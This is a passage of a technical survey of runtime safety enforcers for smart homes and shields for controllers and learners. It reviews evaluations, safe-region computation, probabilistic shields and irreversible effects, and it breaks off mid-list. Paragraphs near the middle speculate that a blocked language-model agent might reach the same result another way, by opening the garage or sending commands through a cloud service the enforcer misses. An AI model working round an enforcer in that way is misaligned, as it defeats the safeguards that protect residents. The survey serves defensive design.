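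A guard inside an app works even if commands are encrypted, because it runs before the app sends anything. If an app on OpenHAB tries to turn off the camera, PatrIoT can stop it regardless of how the command would have travelled. A home with both kinds of enforcer would have fewer gaps than a home with only one. Both would still miss a command that goes from IFTTT to the camera's maker and then to the camera.

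A language-model agent raises the same problem as IFTTT. An agent connected to Home Assistant composes its commands as it runs, so there is no app for an instrumentor to rewrite. Guards like PatrIoT's would miss the commands unless someone built the guard into the platform. A broker could check them like any others, at least for devices that connect through it. None of these four systems was tested with an agent.

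Instrumentation also ties an enforcer to the language of a platform's apps. IoTGuard and the SmartThings version of PatrIoT modify apps written in Groovy. Samsung has since retired the environment that ran those apps, so both enforcers would need new instrumentors to work on SmartThings today. The OpenHAB version of PatrIoT has lasted better. Yahyazadeh and colleagues built it for OpenHAB 2.4, and Nafis and colleagues ran the published code on OpenHAB 3.2. Maverick's link to SmartThings also depended on a Groovy app, but that app only relayed messages, so replacing it should be less work.

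More recent enforcers focus on other parts of the problem. EnfPoly can add commands to meet a deadline, and Sarwar and colleagues' enforcer computes how quantities change between readings. Both theories start from commands that have already reached the enforcer.

### When a rule is already broken

The proof that the rules always hold assumes that they held at the previous step. In a home, this assumption can fail at any time because a person can operate a device by hand. The enforcer must then decide on the next command in a state that already violates the policy, and systems differ in how they handle this.

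Nafis and colleagues found an example while testing Expat. An app had opened the living-room window, and then the air conditioner came on, perhaps because someone pressed its button. That broke the rule about the window, and no enforcer could have prevented it. When the home later went into sleep mode, an app tried to turn off the television. Expat evaluates every rule for every command, so it blocked this one because the window rule was false. PatrIoT and IoTGuard evaluate only the rules that concern the commanded device, so they allowed it.

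Evaluating every rule can even block commands that would fix a violation. Suppose nobody is home, and the front door is unlocked and the stove is on, both against the rules. An app sends "lock door". In the state expected after the command, the door is locked but the stove is still on, so one rule fails and the enforcer denies the command. It also denies "stove off", because the door would still be unlocked. No single command satisfies both rules, so both violations remain. Maverick's developers also describe it as forwarding a command only if all the rules would hold afterwards, but its own corrective actions skip the check, so it can still get the home out of such a state.

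Evaluating only the relevant rules avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which rules are relevant. PatrIoT applies a rule only to the command that the rule names. The rule "Allow opening the window only if the heater and the air conditioner are off" therefore doesn't restrict turning on the air conditioner while the window is open, and the policy writer has to add a second rule for that. An enforcer could instead evaluate every rule and deny a command only if it would make a true rule false. That test would allow both repairs in the example, as well as the command to turn off the television.

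### Tests by the systems' own developers

To test IoTGuard, Celik and colleagues wrote 20 flawed apps, 15 for SmartThings and five in the style of IFTTT. They based the flaws on published research and arranged the apps in six groups. One app broke a rule by itself, unlocking the front door when the lock's battery ran low. The other 11 violations came from interactions between apps. IoTGuard blocked all 12 violations.

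The result shows that IoTGuard works as its developers intended on cases they had in mind. It can't be used to estimate how often IoTGuard would miss a violation in a home, because the same people chose both the violations and the rules that catch them. Even if the 12 cases had been a random sample, a system that misses a fifth of all violations would still have about a 7 percent chance of catching all 12.

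Their second study used apps that they had not written: 35 official SmartThings apps and 30 IFTTT rules, in a simulated home with 29 devices. They triggered every event that an app could respond to. With a separate device for each app, IoTGuard blocked three states, including a light that came on whenever anyone on Twitter used the hashtag #ChristmasSpirit. When the apps shared devices, it blocked 18. (Celik and colleagues give a total of 16 in their abstract, but their detailed results add up to 21.)

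Some of these states were dangerous or at least wasteful, such as a heater that came on in an empty house. Others hardly mattered, such as the six of the 18 that were repeats, where, for example, a second app switched on lights that were already on. The count also depends on which devices each app controls. Celik and colleagues connected any app with a vague description, such as "turn things off", to every switch in the home. A resident who chose one lamp for each app would see fewer conflicts.

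PatrIoT had the largest collection of apps. Yahyazadeh and colleagues installed 33 rules with 122 SmartThings apps, ten rules with 20 OpenHAB apps, and six rules with eight automation programs for a simulated production line. The evidence that PatrIoT blocks what it should comes from six scenarios, three in the homes and three on the production line. In one, a carbon dioxide alarm app tried to text an advertisement before sounding the alarm, and PatrIoT blocked the message. In another, a faulty drain left liquid in a furnace, and PatrIoT stopped the apps from adding more once the level sensor was on. Yahyazadeh and colleagues read all the home apps to learn what each was meant to do, but they don't report an outcome for each one. The evidence for Expat also comes from scenarios, eight of them, in a home with 18 devices, 15 apps and eight rules.

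Mazhar and colleagues made their test of Maverick partly independent by replaying events from Helion, a statistical model of home activity that other researchers had built, on a virtual home with 70 devices. They gave Helion three events to start from, let it predict the next 100, and collected 500 ordinary events and 500 faulty ones. With eight rules in force, Maverick intervened 10 times in the ordinary events (2 percent) and 70 times in the faulty ones (14 percent), although they report 10–14 percent in their discussion. Most of the interventions involved attempts to unlock the door after the resident had left.

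Mazhar and colleagues report that all 80 interventions were correct, based on inspecting the state before and after each one. This inspection could reveal needless interventions, but not violations that Maverick had let through. "Correct" also meant only correct under the rules, and the test didn't measure whether a resident would welcome the interventions. At the measured rate, a home with 500 ordinary events a day would have ten interventions a day. The rules weren't independent of the events either, because the researchers derived them from problems that a security expert had already found in Helion's sequences.

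### Speed

All four systems seem fast enough for a home. IoTGuard added about 90 milliseconds to the half-second a SmartThings app took to respond to an event, and 122 milliseconds when ten apps interacted. Expat added about 63 milliseconds. PatrIoT added 73 milliseconds on the industrial platform, 89 on OpenHAB and 248 on SmartThings, averaging 137. About half of the SmartThings delay came from the lock, which had to run on an outside server because SmartThings didn't offer one. Yahyazadeh and colleagues consider these delays tolerable in a home but too long for real-time systems, which would include some machinery.

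Maverick added only 5 milliseconds per message with 1,000 rules installed. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because Mazhar and colleagues measured the broker without apps or devices, and each rule tested just one value. The rules had a much larger effect on throughput. The number of messages the broker could handle per second fell to a fifth of the normal rate with 100 rules and to 1/42 with 1,000. The drop would not be noticeable in a home with eight rules, but it could matter in a large installation. Mazhar and colleagues suggest evaluating only the rules that mention the changed variable, or dividing the devices among several brokers.

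### A common test bench

Each team had tested its system with its own home, apps and rules, so nobody could tell from the published results which system worked best. Nafis and colleagues built VetIoT to compare the systems. It sets up a virtual home on OpenHAB, generates random sequences of up to 15 events and feeds them to the platform.

VetIoT runs every sequence twice, once without an enforcer and once with one, and compares the final states of the devices. Suppose the front door starts closed. If it ends up open without the enforcer and closed with it, VetIoT reports that the enforcer prevented an unexpected action. If the two runs end differently and the device also left its initial state in the run with the enforcer, the result is "indeterminate". If they end the same way, VetIoT reports nothing.

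This method works from outside the enforcer and requires no changes to it. But it detects blocking whether or not the blocking was justified, so Expat's refusal to turn off the television could count as a success. VetIoT also does not report a violation that the enforcer fails to stop, because the two runs are then identical. To find missed violations and false successes, Nafis and colleagues had to work out the right answers by hand.

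The VetIoT evaluation first repeated the developers' tests and reproduced all eight for Expat, all five taken from PatrIoT and four of six for IoTGuard. The other two IoTGuard tests could not be reproduced from the published description, even manually. The evaluation then ran all three systems on the same home, with the same rules and 140 random sequences. Expat and PatrIoT behaved alike in most cases, and IoTGuard prevented eight fewer unexpected actions. In two of the six batches, VetIoT counted more prevented violations for Expat and PatrIoT than had occurred, because some sequences included manual changes that had already broken a rule.

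The comparison supports the criticism of reachability analysis, since Nafis and colleagues could trace individual failures to missing paths and events. It is weaker evidence for ranking the systems, because the version of IoTGuard tested was written by other people, and two of VetIoT's three creators, Chowdhury and Hoque, had also worked on Expat, PatrIoT and Maverick. The common home and rules came from Expat, whose rules cannot refer to past events, so PatrIoT's temporal operators were not tested. Maverick was not tested either.

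## Shields that look beyond the next step

A command can pass a one-step check and still make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a tank might have levels from 0 to 5 and a rule that the level must never exceed 5. Nothing drains from the tank. If the inlet valve is open at the start of a step, 1 or 2 units flow in during that step, and the enforcer can't predict which. If the valve is closed, nothing flows in. The valve is slow, so a command sets its position for the next step.

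Suppose the tank is at level 3 with the valve open, and an app sends "stay open". The level will rise to 4 or 5, both of which satisfy the rule, so the command passes. If the level reaches 5, it is too late to close the valve, because another 1 or 2 units flow in before the command takes effect. Sending "close" at level 3 would have prevented the overflow, because the level would have stopped at 4 or 5.

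This one-step check at least predicts the water level. Maverick's doesn't, so it would allow "stay open" even at level 5.

### The safety game and the safe region

To find out which commands are safe in the long run, researchers treat control as a game between the controller and the environment. In each state the controller chooses a command, and the environment then chooses one of the next states that the environment model lists for that command. In the tank, the environment chooses whether 1 or 2 units flow in. The controller wins if the rule holds at every step, and the environment wins as soon as the rule fails. The environment is an opponent only in the sense that the controller's choice has to work for every outcome in the model.

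The safe region is the set of states from which the controller can win whatever the environment does. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, give the standard method for computing it, which repeatedly deletes states that have no safe command. Let F(x, u) be the set of possible next states after command u in state x. Then

`S(0) = the states that satisfy the rule`

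`S(k + 1) = the states x in S(k) for which some command u has F(x, u) ⊆ S(k)`

and the program stops when a round deletes nothing.

For the tank, S(0) contains 12 states: six levels, each with the valve open or closed. The first round deletes "level 5, open", because the level must then rise to 6 or 7, and "level 4, open", because the level may rise to 6. The second round tests the remaining states against this smaller set and deletes nothing. "Level 3, open" stays because "close" leads to level 4 or 5 with the valve closed, and every closed state stays because "stay closed" leaves it unchanged. The safe region therefore consists of ten states: valve closed at any level up to 5, and valve open at any level up to 3.

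From any surviving state, the controller has a command that leads only to other surviving states, so it can keep following the rule forever. From a state deleted in round k, every command could lead to a state outside S(k − 1). If such outcomes keep occurring, the system violates the rule within k steps. The method therefore deletes exactly the states from which the controller can't guarantee the rule.

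A shield permits a command only if every possible next state lies in the safe region.

| Valve and command | Passes the one-step check | Permitted by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Open, "stay open" | up to level 3 | up to level 1 |
| Open, "close" | up to level 3 | up to level 3 |
| Closed, "open" | up to level 5 | up to level 3 |
| Closed, "stay closed" | up to level 5 | up to level 5 |

At level 2, for example, the shield blocks "stay open" because the level could reach 4 with the valve still open.

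The fourth premise of the guarantee is that a permitted choice always exists. A one-step check doesn't ensure this, because the tank can reach level 5 with the valve open, where no command is permitted. A shield is stricter and permits a command only if every possible next state is in the safe region, which is constructed so that every state in it has a permitted command. Premise 4 then holds as long as the system starts inside the region.

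The computation can also show, before anyone installs the enforcer, that a rule can't be enforced. For the sunny nursery without an air conditioner, the safe region may be empty, so the parent would have to add a device or accept a weaker rule. In a more cautious model of the tank, where the valve could let in up to 3 units per step, the safe region would include the open valve only up to level 2. The enforcer would not permit "stay open" at any level, so the valve could open for only one step at a time.

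### From traffic lights to learned controllers

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed computing such enforcers automatically, for hardware that is too complex to verify. In their example, a controller sets the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. Its full design might take account of pedestrians, traffic volume and the weather, but the shield needs only three rules:

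- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both have red.

Traffic lights have to show something at every step, so the shield cannot halt the controller or delay its output. It has to correct a wrong output immediately, without information about future steps. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller wrongly orders green for both roads. The shield can keep the farm road green or turn both lights red, but it cannot determine which the controller should have ordered. Bloem and colleagues' shield therefore tracks both possibilities until a later output fits only one of them.

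They also wanted the shield to interfere as little as possible, since the controller may have useful behaviour that the rules don't mention. After a violation, their shield may change the controller's output for at most k consecutive steps. If a second violation occurs during that recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its changes to the output.

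This shield can work without a physical model because the traffic rules concern only the lights and the emergency signal, but a shield for a tank needs one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) added an environment model and applied shields to reinforcement learning. In this method, a program called the learner tries commands, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its choices to increase the total. Because the learner has to try commands before it knows their effects, it needs protection during training as well as afterwards.

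Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new position for at least three seconds. They translate these rules into an automaton, which records how long the valve has been in its current position, and combine it with a second automaton for the water. The resulting game has 602 states, most of them in the safe region.

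The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and if 2 litres flow in each second and none flow out, the level rises from 93 to 99. Similarly, a closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank can lose 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Both thresholds follow from the computation and were not written into the rules.

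Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks a command only when it must. For any blocked command, there is some environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which the command has a non-zero probability of leading to a violation, whatever the controller does afterwards. The guarantee covers only surroundings that behave as the model describes, because the game counts a reading that contradicts the model as a win for the controller. It also assumes that the shield has access to the current state, an assumption that later work on delayed and partial observation relaxes.

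### Offering safe commands or replacing unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the controller chooses a command. A preemptive shield sends the controller a list of safe commands to choose from. A post-posed shield waits for the controller's command and replaces it if it is unsafe. Post-posed shields suit controllers that nobody can change, such as a trained controller or an ordinary automation app, because the controller doesn't have to be designed to work with a shield.

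The post-posed shield then has to choose a replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues let it use any fixed safe command or take the first safe command from a ranking the learner submits. Corsi and colleagues choose the safe command numerically closest to the original, but they regard the best choice as an open problem because the closest command may lead to worse results later.

During training, a replacement also raises the question of which command should get the credit. Suppose the learner proposes "stay open" for the small tank at level 3 and the shield sends "close" instead. The learner can update its estimate of "close" with the reward it received, since that command actually ran. For "stay open", Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options:

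- The learner records a penalty. It may then learn to avoid the command, though without any guarantee.
- The learner records the reward that "close" earned. It then has no reason to avoid "stay open", because in its experience proposing that command works just as well.

With either option, the shield must stay in place after training. A preemptive shield avoids the question because the learner chooses only commands that run.

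A learning algorithm can still converge when a shield is added. The shield and its surroundings form another environment of the same mathematical kind, so an algorithm that converges in such environments also converges in this one. This argument generally requires the learner to see the shield's state as well as the physical state. It also requires the shield to choose replacement actions in the same way throughout training.

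### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings. For the hot-water tank, they made the heater's energy use depend on the water level, with several local minima where a learner might settle for a poor solution. Computing a post-posed shield took less than a second. They trained two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, with and without shields. All the learners reached an optimal strategy, but the shielded ones did so in much less time.

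In the other settings, a robot visited coloured regions of a grid, a car learned to drive round a block, and a submarine collected divers in the Atari game *Seaquest*. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the score. Penalising refused commands did not always help, since in one grid with a moving opponent, only a learner that submitted three ranked commands and received no penalties for refused ones found the best path.

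These results showed that safety during training need not slow learning. They are weaker evidence about physical devices, because premises 2 and 3, a correct recorded state and a complete model, were easier to satisfy than they would be in a real boiler room. The grid shields used exact models of the grids, and the *Seaquest* shield read the oxygen level directly from the simulator.

### Shields that accept some risk

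A shield of the 2017 kind blocks a command if it has any chance of leading to a violation in the model. Suppose the small tank's valve has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time it is told to close. The valve could keep failing until the tank overflowed, so the computation would delete every state in which the valve is open. The shield would then never permit "open", and the tank would stay empty.

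Probabilistic shields use a model called a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state after each command. Let V(s) be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state from state s, and let Q(s, u) be that probability if the controller first sends u and then acts as safely as possible. A common design, the δ-shield, allows u if

`δ × Q(s, u) ≤ V(s)`

for some δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, a command may at most double the lowest achievable risk.

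*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a δ-shield does not guarantee a limit on total risk. In the paper's example, a controller passes through three states. In each of the first two it can send a harmless command or one with a 10 percent chance of disaster, and the third state carries a 10 percent chance whatever it does. The lowest achievable risk is therefore 10 percent in each state. The dangerous command raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is less than double, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows that command both times. A controller that takes both risks reaches disaster with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. With ten such choices before the last state, the probability would be about 0.69, even though the shield allows every command.

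Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can, for every model, both keep every controller's risk within a given limit and leave alone every controller that already respects the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 percent and the system enters room A or room B with equal probability. Each room offers a safe command and a fatal one. A controller that sends the fatal command only in room A respects the limit, as does one that sends it only in room B, but a controller that sends it in both rooms is certain to cause disaster.

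The system arrives in room A, and the controller proposes the fatal command. If the shield blocks it, the shield may be interfering with an acceptable controller. If the shield allows it, the shield has to block the fatal command in room B, which interferes with the other acceptable controller. The shield can't decide correctly because it has no information about what the controller would have done in the room the system never entered. An enforcer has the same difficulty with the family who don't want their lights to reveal whether anyone is home, because that requirement also concerns runs that didn't occur.

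Something has to give, and Heck and colleagues compare several compromises.

| Shield | Keeps the risk within the limit? | Leaves acceptable controllers alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical: only the safest commands | yes | only if the limit is zero |
| δ-shield | no | no |
| Optimistic: assumes the safest behaviour in other runs | no | yes |
| Pessimistic: assumes the worst behaviour in other runs | yes | rarely |
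| Constructed: adds permissions one at a time and checks the total risk | yes | some of them |

The constructed shield starts as a classical shield and takes proposed commands from a log. It permits a new command only if even the worst controller it would then allow stays within the limit. In the example, it might permit the fatal command in room A, after which it would never permit it in room B. The shield can also learn from its own operation, but only between runs. If it granted permissions during a run, it would permit the fatal command in whichever room the system reached, making disaster certain.

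In one test, a simulated power manager served requests from a limited battery, with a 5 percent limit on the risk of failure. Without a shield, a controller that ignored safety failed with a probability of 47.9 percent. A variant of the δ-shield allowed all the controller's commands, so it did not reduce this risk. The classical shield reduced the risk to zero and allowed 77 percent of the choices. The constructed shield that learned during operation allowed 84 percent, with a risk of about 4.7 percent. The difference was larger for a delivery drone with a 20 percent risk limit, where the classical shield allowed 21 percent of the choices and the learning shield allowed 54 percent.

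The guarantee depends on knowing every probability in the model exactly. Counting a tank's states is tedious but feasible, whereas an engineer has to estimate the chance that a particular valve will stick.

### Computing only the near future

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the model. Two valves and ten water levels give 40 states, but adding ten more on/off devices multiplies that number by 1,024. To avoid analysing every state in advance, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute the shield while the system runs. Their method analyses only the states that the system could reach within the next k steps, and does so between the controller's decisions.

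One test of the online shield used a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, where a snake can choose a direction only at crossings. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield computes the risk of a collision for each direction at the next crossing. Looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst. An earlier shield, computed in advance for a similar map, took about six hours to cover ten steps. A simple learner with the online shield won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for one trained without it.

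A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can miss a danger until it is too late to avoid. If the deletion method stops after k rounds, a shield without probabilities that looks k + 1 steps ahead makes the same decisions as one computed for all time. Two steps are therefore enough for the small tank. A valve that took ten steps to close would need a longer look-ahead, and an engineer who hasn't run the full computation may not know how much longer.

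Könighofer and colleagues also give no upper limit on computing time, so they recommend the method only where the controller can wait for the result. A service robot can stop in a corridor while the shield computes, but a tank keeps filling unless the engineer makes "close the valve and wait" the default action.

### Rules that change while the system runs

The rules may change during operation. Corsi and colleagues study a robot that can see only part of its surroundings, so each newly visible obstacle adds a rule about where the robot may not go. Preparing a separate shield for every combination of obstacles is impossible, because even in their coarsest model the visible area has 400 cells, any of which might be blocked, which makes 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations. Instead, they compute one shield per cell in advance and combine the relevant shields as the robot moves.

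A command that every individual shield permits can still lead to a state where no command satisfies them all. Suppose the small tank has a second rule that the valve, once open, must stay open for at least two steps. At level 3, both rules' shields permit "open". One step later, the first shield permits only "close" and the second only "stay open", so no command satisfies both. Corsi and colleagues run the deletion method again on the combined shield to remove such dead ends. For the tank, the resulting shield permits opening the valve only at level 1 or below, because 4 units may flow in before it can close.

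A new rule can also take effect when the system is already outside the new safe region. If someone lowers the tank's limit from 5 to 4 while the level is 3 and the valve is open, the level may reach 5 whatever the shield does. Corsi and colleagues prevent this problem for a robot by treating everything beyond its view as an obstacle and keeping the old shield until the robot is inside the safe region of a new one. They prove that the robot then always has a safe command, as long as the obstacles don't move.

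Preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how finely the space was divided. Combining them at each step took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch. This may still be too slow for the simulated robot, which moved in steps of 0.1 seconds. The simulated robots also sometimes got stuck. The safe region guarantees that a safe command exists, but that command may achieve nothing, such as keeping the tank's valve closed forever.

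### Rules about continuous signals

Signal temporal logic expresses rules about continuous quantities such as temperature or pressure, and measures how far a signal satisfies or violates them. In *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications*, Baird and Coogan use it for a shield that adjusts a controller's numerical command as little as possible. One of their rules requires a quantity to stay within 10 percent of its target, but lets it leave that range for up to two seconds if it then returns and stays there for two seconds.

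At each step, their program looks for the command closest to the proposed one that can still be followed by a sequence of commands that keeps the rule satisfied. The sequence has to end in a persistently safe set, where a known strategy can keep the rule satisfied forever. This set serves as the safe region, and a program can compute it by the same kind of repeated deletion. The calculation took about 0.01 seconds per step when the steps were a second long, and 0.04 seconds when they were a quarter of a second. It becomes much harder as rules get longer or more complicated. Their model of the motion also leaves out disturbances from the environment.

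### What happens after a refusal

Refusing a command can change what its source does next. Könighofer and colleagues measured this by training neural networks to play *Snake* with and without a shield, then removing the shield. Some shields also penalized the learner 100 points for every blocked direction. The table shows how many games out of 1,000 a learner won when its rewards encouraged it to take risks.

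| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalties | 741 | 925 |

Removing the shield reduced wins by 43 for the learner trained without one and by 208 for the learner trained with a strict shield and no penalties. The second learner had never experienced a collision, so it hadn't learned to avoid the directions that lead to one. Adding penalties reduced the dependence on the shield but didn't remove it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early, at a step that might lead to a collision later, which made the link between the two harder to learn. The evidence comes from one computer game, though it agrees with Alshiekh and colleagues' advice to keep the shield after training. In a building, a controller trained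 this way would be more dangerous than one trained without a shield whenever its commands bypassed the enforcer, so its safety depends more heavily on premise 1.

A language-model agent can respond to a refusal by making a new plan within the same task. None of these shields was tested with such an agent, so the effects described here are inferred. The shield also checks any new command the agent sends, so trying again can't by itself take the system out of the safe region. Replanning could also be useful. For example, an agent that learns the tank is too full to open the valve can wait for someone to use some of the water.

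The agent might also look for another way to reach the same result. If the enforcer blocks a command to unlock the front door, the agent could open the garage instead, which may be equally dangerous but covered by no rule, or send the unlock command through a cloud service that the enforcer doesn't intercept. Repeated refusals would then make gaps in premises 1 and 5 more likely to matter, because the agent would keep trying alternatives until one worked.

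Silently replacing the agent's command could also mislead the agent. If it asks to open a valve and the shield closes the valve instead, the agent may plan its next steps as if water were flowing. Returning a refusal with a list of permitted commands, as a preemptive shield does, would give the agent better information for its next attempt.

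## Effects that cannot be undone

If one of the first four premises of the guarantee fails, a violation can occur. The enforcer can then only try to repair the damage, and for some kinds of damage no command will do that. For example, an enforcer that finds the front door of an empty house unlocked can lock it again, but locking it does not remove a stranger who has already walked in.

### What counts as irreversible

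In classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, an action is reversible if some sequence restores the state before it, as *POLAR* (2026) recounts. If "state" meant the whole world, no action would qualify, because the clock has moved on and the motor has used electricity. It is more useful to consider one feature of the world at a time, such as the position of a bolt or the number of strangers in the house. Let f be that feature, w the world before a change and w′ the world after it. The change in f is an irreversible effect if

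`f(v) ≠ f(w) for every world v that the available commands can bring about from w′`

where waiting counts as a command. The feature has to describe a single moment. If f could refer to the past, every change would be irreversible, since `once unlocked` stays true forever after the first unlocking.

Whether a change is reversible under this definition depends on which commands are available. Closing a shut-off valve, for example, is irreversible for the enforcer if software can close the valve but only a person can reopen it. "Can bring about" is also ambiguous when outcomes are uncertain, and planning researchers have since distinguished strong from weak reversibility, among other refinements. For safety, it seems wiser to call a change reversible only if the commands are sure to restore the feature.

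### Three ideas that are easy to confuse with it

A violation can be unavoidable without being irreversible. Suppose the nursery from the earlier example is at its limit of 82°F and the heater is off but still hot. The room will exceed the limit whatever the enforcer does, but it may be cool again an hour later. A system can also stay in the safe region without being able to return to an earlier state. Nothing drains from the small tank, so any water that enters stays there, but the rule about its level can still hold forever.

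Software engineers often call an action irreversible if their program cannot roll it back by restoring a saved copy of the earlier state. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines an irreversible side-effect as one where the runtime, the program that executes an agent's actions, cannot restore the affected world by itself. Its examples include sending an email and deleting a file from a remote store that the runtime does not control, though the store's operator may well have a backup. With devices, restoring a saved copy achieves almost nothing. If the enforcer changes its recorded state from "lamp on" to "lamp off", the lamp stays on, although an ordinary "off" command would turn it off.

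Some changes can be reversed, but at a cost. An open window in January lets warm air out of a house, for example, and the heating can replace it for the price of the gas. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise their work, classes an action as "irreversible" if no compensation exists or if the cost would be prohibitive. That may suit an agent deciding whether to change its plan, but in a policy it is better to separate the two cases, because what counts as prohibitive depends on who pays and how urgent the matter is.

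### Four hard cases

The table applies the definition to several features of each case.

| Case | Feature of the world | Can commands restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Door unlocked for a minute | bolt position | yes, with "lock" |
| | no stranger inside | no |
| Sprinklers soak a room | water flow | yes, with "off" |
| | dry floor | yes, by heating and waiting |
| | working laptop on the floor | no |
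| Two chemicals mixed | empty vessel | yes, with "open drain" |
| | separate ingredients | only if the plant can separate them |
| Dose of medicine given | pump stopped | yes, with "stop" |
| | no drug in the blood | by waiting, or sooner if a second pump holds an antidote |
| | no injury from the drug | no |

The same command can have an irreversible effect one day but not the next. If a door is unlocked for a minute and nobody comes in, relocking it restores everything that anyone cares about. A list of "irreversible commands" therefore can't fully replace the definition of an irreversible effect, though it may be the best that a policy author can write. Reversibility also depends heavily on the equipment. A chemical plant can recover salt from water by evaporation, but it usually can't recover two compounds that have reacted.

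In each case, a single command restores the state of a device. An enforcer would record that state and probably little else. After the door is relocked, the enforcer's record reads "residents away, door locked", whether or not a burglar is in the house.

### Corrective actions

A policy in Maverick pairs each invariant with a sequence of corrective actions. Mazhar and colleagues give two actions for the rule that the front door is locked whenever the residents are away: drop a command to unlock the door and, if the lock reports that it is already open, send "lock". Maverick may need several rounds of corrections to reach a safe state, meaning one where all the invariants hold.

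A second tool, the policy analyser, checks the policy before installation. It first looks for rules that permit every state or none, then tests whether the corrective actions for each invariant can lead back to a safe state. If a correction breaks another invariant, the corrections for that invariant must also lead to a safe state. The analyser treats people and apps as part of the environment and establishes that at least one path to a safe state exists. This guarantee is much weaker than that of a shield, which has to succeed against every behaviour in its model. Some weakening is unavoidable because no corrective action could keep a valve open if a resident closed it by hand every time.

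Mazhar and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every system and every unsafe starting state, whether the system can return to safety. They show that such a program would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given computation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question in all cases. His model of a computer, the Turing machine, has an endless tape of cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The proof turns any such machine into a home:

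1. Each cell becomes a device, and the symbol in the cell becomes the state of the device.
2. Two further variables hold the machine's internal state and the position p of its head.
3. The policy counts the home as safe only if the internal state is the halting state.
4. Each instruction becomes a corrective action. "In state q₀, on reading b, write a, move right and enter state q₁" becomes "set device p to a, set the internal state to q₁ and add 1 to p".

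Every correction carries out one step of the computation, so the home becomes safe exactly if the machine halts.

The construction needs an unlimited number of devices, but the analyser assumes finitely many devices and variables. It also assumes that each variable has finitely many values, because two unbounded counters are enough to simulate a Turing machine. With these limits, a program can in principle search every state. The theorem therefore does not apply to an actual house, where the difficulty is the number of states. If each of the 70 devices in Maverick's virtual test home had only two states, there would be about 10²¹ combinations.

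The analyser also assumes that devices carry out commands and report accurately, that communication is reliable, that commands and reports arrive one at a time, and that no state violates more than one invariant. The last assumption is false for the policy in Mazhar and colleagues' evaluation. One of its rules requires the air conditioner to be off if the heater is on, and another requires the heater to be off if the air conditioner is on. These rules are equivalent, so any state that violates one violates both. Maverick itself can handle several violations at once.

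### What the published rules protect

All eight invariants in that evaluation concern device states that another command can restore: a locked door, an open water valve, and a stove, cooktop, coffee maker, heater or air conditioner that is off. Four of the rules are for security or safety and are meant to prevent theft or fire, and the other four are for efficiency. None of the eight refers to the theft or fire itself, so Maverick can return the home to a "safe" state after a burglary by locking the door.

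PatrIoT's 33 home policies follow a similar pattern. Yahyazadeh and colleagues label each one with goals such as "safety" or "energy saving", but don't classify them by reversibility. The counts below are an interpretation of their list and Maverick's. The second row contains rules that concern restorable states and have goals that include safety, security or protection from damage.

| What the rule restricts | Maverick | PatrIoT |
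|---|---|---|
| An action that nobody can undo | 0 | 2 |
| A restorable state, with possible lasting harm | 4 | 22 |
| A restorable state, with discomfort or waste | 4 | 9 |

The two policies in the first row restrict text messages and web requests. A message that has reached a stranger's phone cannot be recalled. A few of the other placements are debatable. For example, the rule that stops an energy-saving app from turning off the refrigerator is labeled "convenience", although spoiled food cannot be restored. Six policies put time limits on switching devices such as a water pump on and off. Switching a device thousands of times causes permanent wear, even though each switch can be reversed.

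Corrective actions are still useful against irreversible harm because they shorten the time in which it can occur. Suppose a burglar tries the door at random, on average once in 30 days. If the door stays unlocked for eight hours, the chance of a break-in is about one in 90. If the enforcer relocks it within ten seconds, the chance is about one in 260,000. A stove left on usually takes a while to start a fire, so turning it off after a minute may prevent nearly all the danger. A text message or an injection leaves no time for correction, so the enforcer has to refuse the command.

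### When refusing does the damage

Refusing a command can also cause lasting harm. An example is the furnace on Yahyazadeh and colleagues' simulated production line, where PatrIoT prevents overflows by stopping the apps from adding anything once the level sensor is on. The ban includes water, which one app adds to cool the mixture when the reaction between the metal and two compounds heats it up. The published apps and policies allow the following sequence:

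1. Some of the last batch stays in the furnace, below the height of the level sensor.
2. An app adds the metal and opens the first compound valve, and the rising liquid turns the level sensor on.
3. The mixture heats up until the temperature sensor trips, and another app sends "open water valve".
4. PatrIoT denies the command because the level sensor is on.
5. The app that opens the drain waits for the quality sensor to report "passed", which normally happens only after cooling.

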